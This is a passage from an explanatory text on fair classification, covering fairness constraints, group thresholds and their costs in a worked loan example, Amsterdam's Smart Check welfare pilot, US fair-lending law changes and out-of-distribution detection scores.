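A larger λ produces a smaller gap and usually more errors, but nobody knows in advance which λ will produce the gap they want. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solve this by treating the choice as a game. A learner picks classifiers to make the total as small as possible, and an auditor sets a penalty λₖ for each constraint k to make it as large as possible. The total is

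error + sum over constraints of λₖ × (gap in constraint k − tolerated gap).

The learner and the auditor are both parts of one program. The auditor gains by raising the penalty on a constraint that the learner violates, so the learner does best by satisfying the constraints.

1. The auditor starts with the same penalty on every constraint.
2. The program converts the penalties into an extra cost, or a discount, for flagging each training case.
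3. An ordinary training algorithm fits a classifier that minimises the total cost. It only has to accept a separate cost for each case and needs no information about fairness.
4. The auditor measures the gaps that this classifier produces and shifts the penalties towards the constraints it violates most.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps every classifier. It stops when neither player could improve its result by more than a small preset amount against the other's average play.
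6. For each new case, the finished system picks one of the stored classifiers at random and uses its answer.

Suppose the lender wants demographic parity. With two groups, the extra costs must cancel out across the population. Group B is a quarter the size of group A, so an extra cost of 0.2 units for refusing someone in group B comes with a discount of 0.05 in group A. Refusing an applicant from group B with default probability p now costs 1 − p + 0.2 on average, while approving the loan costs 3p as before. Refusal is cheaper only if p is above 0.30. In group A, the same calculation lowers the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.24. An applicant with a default probability of 0.27 therefore gets the loan in group B but not in group A. If the classifier doesn't take group membership as an input, the extra cost affects applicants through the features that correlate with group membership.

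The finished system doesn't need a record of an applicant's group, although the training data must include one. The method works for any fairness definition that compares rates among people the developer can list beforehand, such as the applicants in group B who repaid. It doesn't work for predictive parity, which compares rates among the people the classifier flags, because those people change with every new classifier.

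The gap on new cases can exceed the tolerated gap by a margin that depends on the number of training cases from each group. At best, this margin is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. With a quarter as many training cases as group A, the lender's group B would have a margin about twice as large.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. It matched or beat three alternatives: reweighting the training data, changing some training labels, and using separate rules for each group. Reweighting gave good accuracy for the gap it reached, but that gap was often still substantial. Nearly all the methods reduced the gaps considerably with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where errors rose more.

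### After training: separate rules for each group

Hardt and colleagues adjust how a model's output is turned into decisions and leave the model itself unchanged. For equal opportunity, they set a separate decision threshold for each group so that the same share of people who would repay gets a loan in each group. Many pairs of thresholds achieve this, and a numerical search finds the pair with the lowest expected loss.

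Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match at once. Changing a group's threshold moves it along its own ROC curve, the plot of true positive rate against false positive rate. With thresholds alone, two groups can have the same pair of rates only where their curves meet, and they may meet only at the useless ends, where the lender flags everybody or nobody. The lender can reach the area below each curve by randomising some decisions, for instance by refusing everyone above an upper threshold, approving everyone below a lower one, and drawing lots in between. The best pair of rates available to both groups lies on the boundary of the area under both curves, so the lender has to treat every group as inaccurately as the group that the score predicts worst.

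When a developer has only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the rule consists of four numbers. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes them as the probabilities of a positive decision for each combination of the model's prediction and the person's group. In the loan example, the rule of this kind with the lowest expected loss leaves group B's decisions unchanged and raises group A's false positive rate from 6.7% to 15%, while keeping its true positive rate at 60%.

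Let f be the share of group A's cases in which the lender follows the model, and u the share that it flags whatever the model's answer. Then

- for defaulters, 0.6 × f + u = 0.60,
- for repayers, 0.067 × f + u = 0.15.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.533 × f = 0.45, so f is 84.4% and u is 9.4%. The lender clears the remaining 6.25% regardless of the model's output.

| Group A | Following the model | With the randomised rule |
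|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 480 | 480 |
| Flagged, would repay | 480 | 1,080 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |
| Precision | 50% | 31% |

The lottery clears 30 defaulters whom the model had caught and flags 30 whom it had missed. It also clears 30 repayers whom the model had flagged, but flags 630 whom it had cleared. The lender therefore refuses 600 more repayers without catching any more defaulters. The cost of its errors rises from 2,160 to 2,760 units, which erases about 42% of the model's savings compared with approving everybody. Nobody in group B is better off, and the lender still refuses the applicant who scored 0.27.

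Equal opportunity would cost the lender less here and would help group B. The lender could randomly release five in nine of group B's flagged applicants, lowering the group's false positive rate to 6.7%. This would release 133 applicants who would repay and 133 who would default, at a net cost of 267 units. A separate threshold for group B would cost even less, because it would release the least risky applicants first.

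Hardt and colleagues defend the burden that equalized odds places on the lender. Under an ordinary profit-maximising rule, a small group that the model predicts badly bears the consequences, and the lender may have little reason to fix the model. Under equalized odds, the lender bears the cost of the inaccuracy, which it can reduce by collecting better data. They recommend improving the model first and adjusting its decisions only when further improvement is not possible. The incentive is real, but until the lender responds to it, the 600 refused borrowers are also harmed because they go without loans.

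Hardt and colleagues estimated these costs with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Their hypothetical lender makes money on people with less than an 18% chance of falling at least 90 days behind on any account. The table shows its profit as a share of what it could earn by setting the most profitable threshold separately for each of four racial groups.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
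| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would have. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group, because the scores were less accurate for minorities and the rule applied that lower accuracy to everyone.

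### Which stage works best

Group thresholds are quick to compute and work with any model already in use. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether methods with access to the training process do better, as many researchers had assumed. They used 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. For each dataset they trained 1,000 models, using various combinations of four ordinary algorithms and five fairness methods, with 50 random settings for each. They then took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and gave each racial group its own threshold. For any given gap in error rates between groups, this model was at least as accurate as all the others, within statistical uncertainty.

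Earlier studies had often found the opposite, but Cruz and Hardt point to two flaws in such comparisons. Researchers usually required group thresholds to close the gap completely but allowed competing methods a small remaining gap, which makes it easier to be accurate. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, ran their own method with tolerances of up to 0.1. The competing methods also sometimes started from better models. To separate the quality of the scores from the effect of the constraint, Cruz and Hardt take a fairness-constrained model and reset its group thresholds for the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this unprocessing. Any remaining advantage must come from better scores, which anyone could combine with group thresholds.

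The result agrees with the proof by Hardt and colleagues that if scores are close to the true probabilities, the best group thresholds on those scores are close to the best rule any method could find. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that constrained training with all available features is never worse than adjusting a finished model, and generally better. Both can be true because there was very little left to gain on these datasets. Constrained training also takes longer. Agarwal and colleagues' method took about ten times as long as ordinary training of the same type of model.

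Cruz and Hardt tested only data in tables and only gaps in error rates, so their result may not hold for scans or faces, where scores can be much further from the true probabilities. The result also depends on the lender knowing each applicant's group and being legally allowed to use it.

Newer tests mostly support them. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared changing the data, constraining the training and adjusting the finished model, using artificial records that imitate real data while protecting people's privacy. In 11,088 comparisons, adjusting the finished model gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than changing the data in 73% of cases and than constraining the training in 79%. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) compared its own mixture of models trained on reweighted data with the method of Agarwal and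 colleagues and with a newer way of adjusting finished models. On a standard income dataset, with equal opportunity as the goal, the methods differed in accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On the COMPAS data, the mixture did better than the other two.

The choice of fairness definition can matter far more than the choice of method. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) tried to satisfy several definitions approximately at once. Their method searches for the best combination of true and false positive rates that a model's scores allow in each group, then reaches those rates with thresholds and lotteries like the one worked out above. They limited the gaps in flag rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision to 5 percentage points. The table compares the results with an unconstrained model and an existing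 method that targets only equalized odds. Gaps are in percentage points. For the income data, each figure is the largest gap between any two of five groups.

| | COMPAS: no constraint | COMPAS: equalized odds | COMPAS: four limits | Income: no constraint | Income: equalized odds | Income: four limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 61% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Gap in flag rate | 28 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
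| Gap in true positive rate | 27 | 9 | 3 | 24 | 6 | 5 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 19 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Gap in precision | 7 | 14 | 7 | 23 | 33 | 7 |
| Gap in share of positives among people not flagged | 3 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 14 | 23 |

Aiming at equalized odds lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, but it widened the gap in precision on both datasets, in line with Chouldechova's identity. Imposing all four limits lowered accuracy by 7 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. A better algorithm would hardly help, because even a rule that Jiang and Dobriban optimised on the test data reached only 62% and 69% accuracy.

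Small gaps can also be misleading. If the lender flagged a tenth as many people in each group, with the same precision as before, the model would catch 6% of defaulters in both groups. The false positive rates would be 0.7% in group A and 1.5% in group B, and the flag rates would be 1.2% and 2.4%. All four gaps would be within 5 points, but the model would be almost useless, and a repayer in group B would still be more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A.

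In another experiment on the income data, Jiang and Dobriban set 10-point limits on the gaps in true positive rates, in precision and in the share of positives among people not flagged. The method came within about a point of all three limits. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates, which they did not limit, grew from 9 points to 57.

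## Where fairness constraints break down in use

A developer can check a fairness constraint only on past cases, so a system may pass every test before launch and still treat groups unequally afterwards. It can also satisfy the constraint in a way that helps nobody or is illegal.

### When default rates change

Asking what happens when base rates change by different amounts in different groups, Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, found that some fairness definitions survive and others don't. They assume that each group's defaulters still resemble its earlier defaulters on paper, and its repayers resemble its earlier repayers. The model then flags the same share of defaulters and the same share of repayers as before, so a system that satisfied equalized odds still does. The flag rate and the precision, however, also depend on the base rate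 p:

flag rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate,

precision = p × true positive rate ÷ flag rate.

Suppose the default rate in group B rises from 20% to 30%, while group A's stays at 10%.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |
| Flag rate | 24% | 28.5% |
| Precision | 50% | 63% |

The flag rate in group A is still 12% and the precision is still 50%. The loan model has therefore lost predictive parity, and the gap in flag rates has grown from 12 to 16.5 percentage points, although nobody has changed the model.

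A lender that had achieved demographic parity would almost certainly lose it too. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier with fixed thresholds can keep demographic parity after such a shift only if the two groups' base rates change in one exact proportion. For example, if the difference between the true and false positive rates is the same in both groups, both base rates have to move by the same number of percentage points.

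Their remedy is to estimate the new base rates from recent applications, correct the scores and choose new thresholds, all without waiting to see who defaults. One way to estimate p is to solve the first formula for it. With 28.5% of group B flagged, p = (0.285 − 0.15) ÷ (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.30.

All of this assumes that defaulters look the same as before. Suppose instead that 200 people in group B who would normally have repaid lose their jobs after getting a decision, and default. Their applications haven't changed, so the model still flags 480 people in group B. It had flagged only 15% of the 200, or 30 people, so it now catches 270 of 600 defaulters, or 45%, against 60% in group A. The flag rates hold steady, but the true positive rates are no longer equal. The estimate of p would also be wrong, since a flag rate of 24% still gives the old value of 20%. A real recession would probably bring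 both kinds of change, so a lender can't count on equalized odds holding through one.

### One tool on eight datasets

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* evaluates ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source package Fairlearn that gives each group its own thresholds. The eight tests covered reoffending, incomes, law school, consumer loans, agricultural loans, health care, school results and a benchmark collection, though two used the same law school data. Each test used two or three models, giving 21 combinations of test and model. The main measure was the largest difference in flag rates between any two groups.

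The tool narrowed this gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5. In one law school model, the gap shrank from 35 points to 3. In a model for agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business, it grew from 0.9 points to 3.1. The paper recommends measuring the gap first and being wary of adjusting a model that is already nearly equal. That seems sensible, although a gap of less than one point has almost no room to shrink, and a gap of three points is still small.

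In four of the five cases where a large gap failed to shrink, the cause was that some groups had fewer than 30 test records. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and only one Native American defendant, so the flag rate for Native Americans could only be 0% or 100%. One model had a gap in error rates of 100 points with these groups included and 30 points without them. Without the small groups, the tool narrowed the gap in flag rates for all six models of reoffending and income.

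In the fifth case, the tool chose its thresholds on the same records used to train the model. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on those records are a poor guide to its scores on new people. On the school data, the gap grew from 24 points to 36. Choosing the thresholds on records kept out of training reduced the gap to less than one point.

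The evaluation also tested a continuous monitor based on CUSUM (cumulative sum), which can catch a persistent problem that looks tolerable at any single check. At each observation, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 11 points to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total passes 10. A gap of 12 points, as in the loan example, would take 11 observations to trigger an alert. After group B's default rate rose and the gap reached 16.5 points, two would be enough.

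To test the monitor, the researcher simulated a shift that moved each adjusted model 60% of the way back to its original gap. The monitor flagged nine of the 21 models within two observations of launch because the tool had never brought their gaps below 10 points. One was an income model whose gap had fallen from 29 points to 19, which a single audit would have recorded as an improvement. Five other models had met the 10-point standard, and the monitor flagged them seven or eight observations into the shift. It never flagged the remaining seven. The gap in one of them rose from 1 point to about 13, but the test ended before the excess had accumulated enough to trigger an alert.

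The size of each shift was fixed in advance, so the test shows how this monitor responds to a given change but can't show how often fairness deteriorates in practice.

### Small groups and intersections

Groups larger than eight people can also give misleading results. The lender's 15% false positive rate in group B comes from 1,600 repayers, so it is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. With 40 repayers, the uncertainty would be about 11 points. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups is even less reliable. If ten groups of 40 repayers all had a true false positive rate of 15%, the measured gap would still average about 17 points.

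Excluding groups below a minimum size gives a more stable fairness measure, but then nobody checks how the system treats people in those groups. A lender can instead combine several years of applications or report an uncertainty range with each rate.

Group averages can also hide differences between subgroups. Suppose that four subgroups each contain the same number of people who would have repaid, and that a different model refuses the following shares of them.

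| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Group B | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model passes fairness tests by ethnic group and by sex, yet in group A it refuses reliable women three times as often as reliable men. Testing every combination of traits soon leaves too little data for each one. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, and the lender's 1,200 defaulters would average only 30 in each.

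Kearns and colleagues proposed a partial answer in 2018. In their version of the game between learner and auditor, the auditor searches a very large family of subgroups for the one with the largest fairness violation. It weights each violation by the size of the subgroup, which keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating but also permits larger disparities in smaller subgroups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

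Few organisations have tried as hard as Amsterdam to build a fair classifier, or disclosed as much about the result. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. Amsterdam wanted its own system, Smart Check, to avoid such failures. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives MIT Technology Review's account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the statistical analysis.

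Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications go to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of such investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

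The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. Developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

For its fairness test, the city used the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. In the loan example, this would be 6% in group A and 12% in group B. The city preferred this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

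The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, opposed the project throughout. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

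| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by the city's measure, but its flags were more likely to be correct for them than for Dutch applicants. This was the same conflict between fairness measures that had divided ProPublica and Northpointe. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

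The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and needing investigation. This almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The model already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting increased that disparity. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by background couldn't guarantee fair treatment of groups such as migrant women.

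Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did across almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

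Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases had been labelled as needing investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of people in practice, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. A low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, but chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, chance alone would produce a difference between the sexes at least this large about one time in ten.

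Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a choice, since it returned the decisions to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. The two published accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city couldn't compare their decisions on the same applicants. That comparison would have been the best evidence for choosing between the model and the caseworkers.

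The pilot is a strong argument for measuring fairness again after launch. The city had followed most of the standard advice, but its pre-launch tests still failed to predict which groups the model would treat worse.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Smart Check learned from investigators' judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If investigators had judged some groups more harshly than others, the model could have learned the same bias.

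A fairness test can't detect mistaken accusations in the records it uses. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 whose applications contain serious errors. Investigators correctly identify those 100 in each group, but in the second group they also blame 100 people who did nothing wrong. Tested against these records, a model that reproduces them exactly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. In reality, it wrongly flags 100 of the 900 innocent people in the second group, or 11%, and none in the first.

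There is some evidence of this from hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The result looked equal by the usual measures, but data from audit studies, which typically compare employers' responses to matched applicants from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

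Demographic parity avoids the problem because it ignores recorded outcomes, but this means it also ignores real differences between groups. An organisation can also have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of cases without knowing the original decision. The sample has to include people nobody flagged, because re-examining the applications the model flagged, as Amsterdam's investigators did, can't reveal errors the model missed. Choosing a less subjective outcome helps too, though even a missed loan payment may reflect how much extra time the lender gave different customers.

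### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that the result may be indefensible even when the data are sound and the fairness constraint holds. Most fairness methods minimise a gap between groups, and an algorithm can often close the gap most easily by treating the better-off group worse, or by treating everyone worse, which philosophers call levelling down. The lender's equalized odds rule did this when it refused an additional 600 reliable borrowers in group A without helping anyone in group B.

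In the consumer loan data from the eight-dataset evaluation, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. ThresholdOptimizer brought the ratio to 0.97, close to equality. But the model had originally flagged less than 4% of all borrowers as likely to default, and it now flagged about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. Anyone who saw only the ratio would have thought that poorer borrowers had gained. The fairness constraint was not the only cause of the increase, because the tool also chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on defaulters and on repayers. This gives missed defaults much more weight than the original threshold did. Nobody ran the comparison that would separate the two effects.

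Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for each group instead of equality between groups. The lender could require, for instance, that no group have a false positive rate above 10%. Group A already meets this standard. In group B, the lender could approve a random third of the flagged applicants, of whom 80 would repay and 80 would default. That costs 160 units, compared with 600 for the equalized odds rule, and nobody in group A loses a loan. It would still do some harm, because 80 more people in group B would take on debts they won't repay.

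Defenders of equality can reply that the loss to group A is temporary if Hardt and colleagues are right that the cost will push lenders to collect better data, though whether lenders respond this way is an empirical question. The objection is also weaker where resources are fixed. If a city has enough staff to investigate only 500 applications, investigating one group less often means investigating another more often, so the total burden stays the same. Some people also hold that unequal treatment by a public authority is wrong in itself, which could justify some loss of accuracy.

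With minimum standards, somebody has to decide what is good enough, and a large gap may remain between groups that meet the standard. But unlike a single gap or ratio, minimum standards make the developer look at what happens to each group.

### US law on group-aware rules

With a separate threshold for each group, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions. If the groups are racial, this is very likely illegal in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. For hiring, the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* explicitly makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A classifier that scores job applicants could well count as such a test.

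Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule applied to everybody can still be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised this doctrine for almost 50 years. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer advocacy group NCLC, quotes the old official commentary, under which a lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

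This gave lenders a reason to look for a less discriminatory model. A lender could train hundreds of models with different features and settings, discard those that were much worse at predicting default, and choose the remaining model with the smallest disparity. Suppose one model's errors cost 2,180 units instead of 2,160, but its false positive rate in group B was 11% instead of 15%. The lender would need group labels to find that model but not to use it, and every applicant would face the same threshold. The search can succeed because models with nearly the same overall accuracy often make different mistakes.

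The federal government has withdrawn from this approach. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, followed in April 2026 with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Bureau argues that the statute bans discrimination but lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on under other laws. It had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August.

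The new Regulation B, which has applied since 21 July 2026, still covers neutral criteria that a lender uses as stand-ins for protected characteristics to advantage or disadvantage people. Because this wording includes advantages, a lender that picked features to approve more people from one group might face a claim from someone in another. For-profit lenders could previously offer special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the rule no longer lets them use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

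Courts may still reverse these changes. Fair housing and community reinvestment groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C., in May. The companies' business includes helping lenders detect and reduce bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, as Consumer Finance Monitor later reported. A second group sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

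Even if the rule stands, other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted them for housing in 2015, and the NCLC takes that to include mortgages. Congress wrote them into the employment statute, so an agency can't remove them by changing a regulation. States also have their own laws. Mondaq's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* cites new disparate-impact rules in New Jersey and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender whose AI models may have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. A national lender still has reason to search for a less discriminatory model, but much less reason under federal law than a year ago.

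### Testing without group labels

A search of this kind, like any fairness test, requires data on which group each person belongs to. The CFPB's Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*) restricts what lenders may ask about protected characteristics but requires them to collect some data for monitoring. Where the data are missing, US lenders and regulators have often guessed people's race from their surnames and addresses.

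Wrong guesses about group membership can make a gap look smaller. Suppose the lender's method puts 5% of group A in group B and 20% of group B in group A, regardless of whether the model flagged them. The measured false positive rates would be 7.0% and 13.2%, a gap of about 6 percentage points instead of the true 8. If the errors depend on the model's decision, the gap can look larger. A method based on addresses might correctly identify 200 of the 240 group B repayers whom the model flagged, because they live in segregated neighbourhoods, but only 600 of the other 1,360. If it made no mistakes about group A, it would put group B's false positive rate at 25% instead of the true 15%.

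*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* identifies conditions under which adjusting decisions with faulty group labels still reduces the true gap in error rates between groups. A lender would need some reliable labels to check whether those conditions hold, perhaps from applicants who volunteer the information.

European data protection law prohibits processing data about ethnicity, religion, health and certain other sensitive characteristics unless an exception applies. This prohibition does not cover sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include systems for credit scoring and for deciding eligibility for public benefits. These providers may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not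 be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It also proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

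Outsiders who want to test a system may also be unable to get the records they need. Amsterdam could not lawfully give journalists its records on individual applicants, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them on its own data, returning only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports considers this a possible template for auditing public systems without exposing anyone's records. The method requires some trust in the organisation being audited, and Amsterdam was unable to reproduce all of its own earlier results.

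## Alerts for single cases unlike the training data

Confidence thresholds and fairness constraints both rely on past cases, so neither helps much with an application unlike any the lender has handled. An out-of-distribution (OOD) alert should flag such an application even when the model scores it with high confidence. The alert can detect some kinds of difference better than others, and its usefulness depends on how rare such applications are.

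### Kinds of shift

Li and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, which changes how a case looks but not which category it belongs to, from semantic shift, which introduces a kind of case the model has no category for. A scan from a new machine is an example of covariate shift, because a tumour on it is still a tumour. If a network that sorts lung scans into normal, benign and malignant is given a knee scan, the shift is semantic, because none of the three answers can be right.

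A loan applicant whose whole income comes from a source no earlier borrower had is an example of covariate shift. This person will either repay or default, so a right answer exists. An example of semantic shift is a request to postpone payments on an existing loan, submitted on the form for new loans. The model would still calculate a probability of default, but neither approval nor refusal would answer the request.

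*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also describes concept shift. In concept shift, P(y | x), the chance of each outcome y given a case's recorded features x, changes while P(x), the distribution of the features, stays the same, whereas covariate shift changes only P(x). The 200 people in group B who lost their jobs after getting a decision were an example of concept shift. Their applications were ordinary, so no check of single applications could have flagged them.

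An alert isn't always the best response to covariate shift. A hospital would usually prefer a network that reads scans from the new machine correctly to one that sends them all to a radiologist. Li and colleagues point out that developers design networks to ignore such changes, for instance so that a tumour gets the same answer wherever it appears in the picture. The better this works, the harder it is to tell from the network's output that anything has changed.

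### Checks on the raw input

The simplest alerts compare the input with fixed limits and don't involve the classifier. They work especially well for tabular data such as loan applications, because a person can say which values make sense in each column, which isn't possible for a single pixel in an image. A lender can flag an applicant aged 7, an employment code that does not occur in the training data, a missing income, or debt payments larger than income. Such checks also catch technical faults. If a partner's website sent monthly incomes in a field meant for yearly ones, its applicants' incomes would appear twelve times too small, and a minimum income limit would flag many of them.

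Other limits come from the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built checks with both types of limit for software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. One check compares the aircraft's position and angles with set ranges, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. Another measures the brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, the amount of detail) of each picture, and flags the picture if any of the four values is more extreme than nearly all of those in the training data.

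False alarms accumulate when each column has its own limit. If a loan form has 30 unrelated columns and each limit flags 1% of ordinary applicants, together they flag 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of them. To keep the total at 5%, each limit could flag only about 0.17%. Separate limits also miss strange combinations, such as an income two standard deviations below average with spending two standard deviations above it. Each value might pass, although hardly anyone has both.

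### Four OOD scores

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score reduces a case to one number. The oldest common score is the largest softmax probability, the confidence score described earlier. The system flags a case when this probability is low.

The energy score uses the logits directly:

energy score = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The system flags low energy scores. Many papers negate the score and flag high values instead. The scan with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has an energy score of 2.41. A scan with logits of −3, −4 and −5 has the same softmax probabilities, with a maximum of 0.665, but its energy score is −2.59. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities don't show when the evidence for every category is weak.

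Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal representation of a case, usually the list of numbers h in the layer just before the logits. The developer runs the training cases through the network and calculates the average representation μ_c for each category c. The developer also calculates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary around those averages and how they vary together. The OOD score of a new case is its squared distance from the nearest average:

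d² = smallest value over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The system flags a case when the squared distance d² is large. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations that are unusual in the training data. The formula also works on the columns of a loan form. If income and spending have a correlation of 0.9, an applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 4.2. An applicant who is two standard deviations below average on income and two above on spending has a squared distance of 80, although neither value is more extreme on its own.

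The nearest-neighbour method compares h with individual training cases instead of averages. It uses the distance to the k-th closest case, for example the tenth, so that one unusual training case can't make a new case look familiar. This works even when the training cases form irregular clusters, but the developer has to store their representations and search them for each new case.

### Setting the alert threshold

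Developers usually calculate the OOD score for every case in a calibration set of familiar cases, then set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. In a set of 1,000 past applications, the alert would flag the 50 most unusual.

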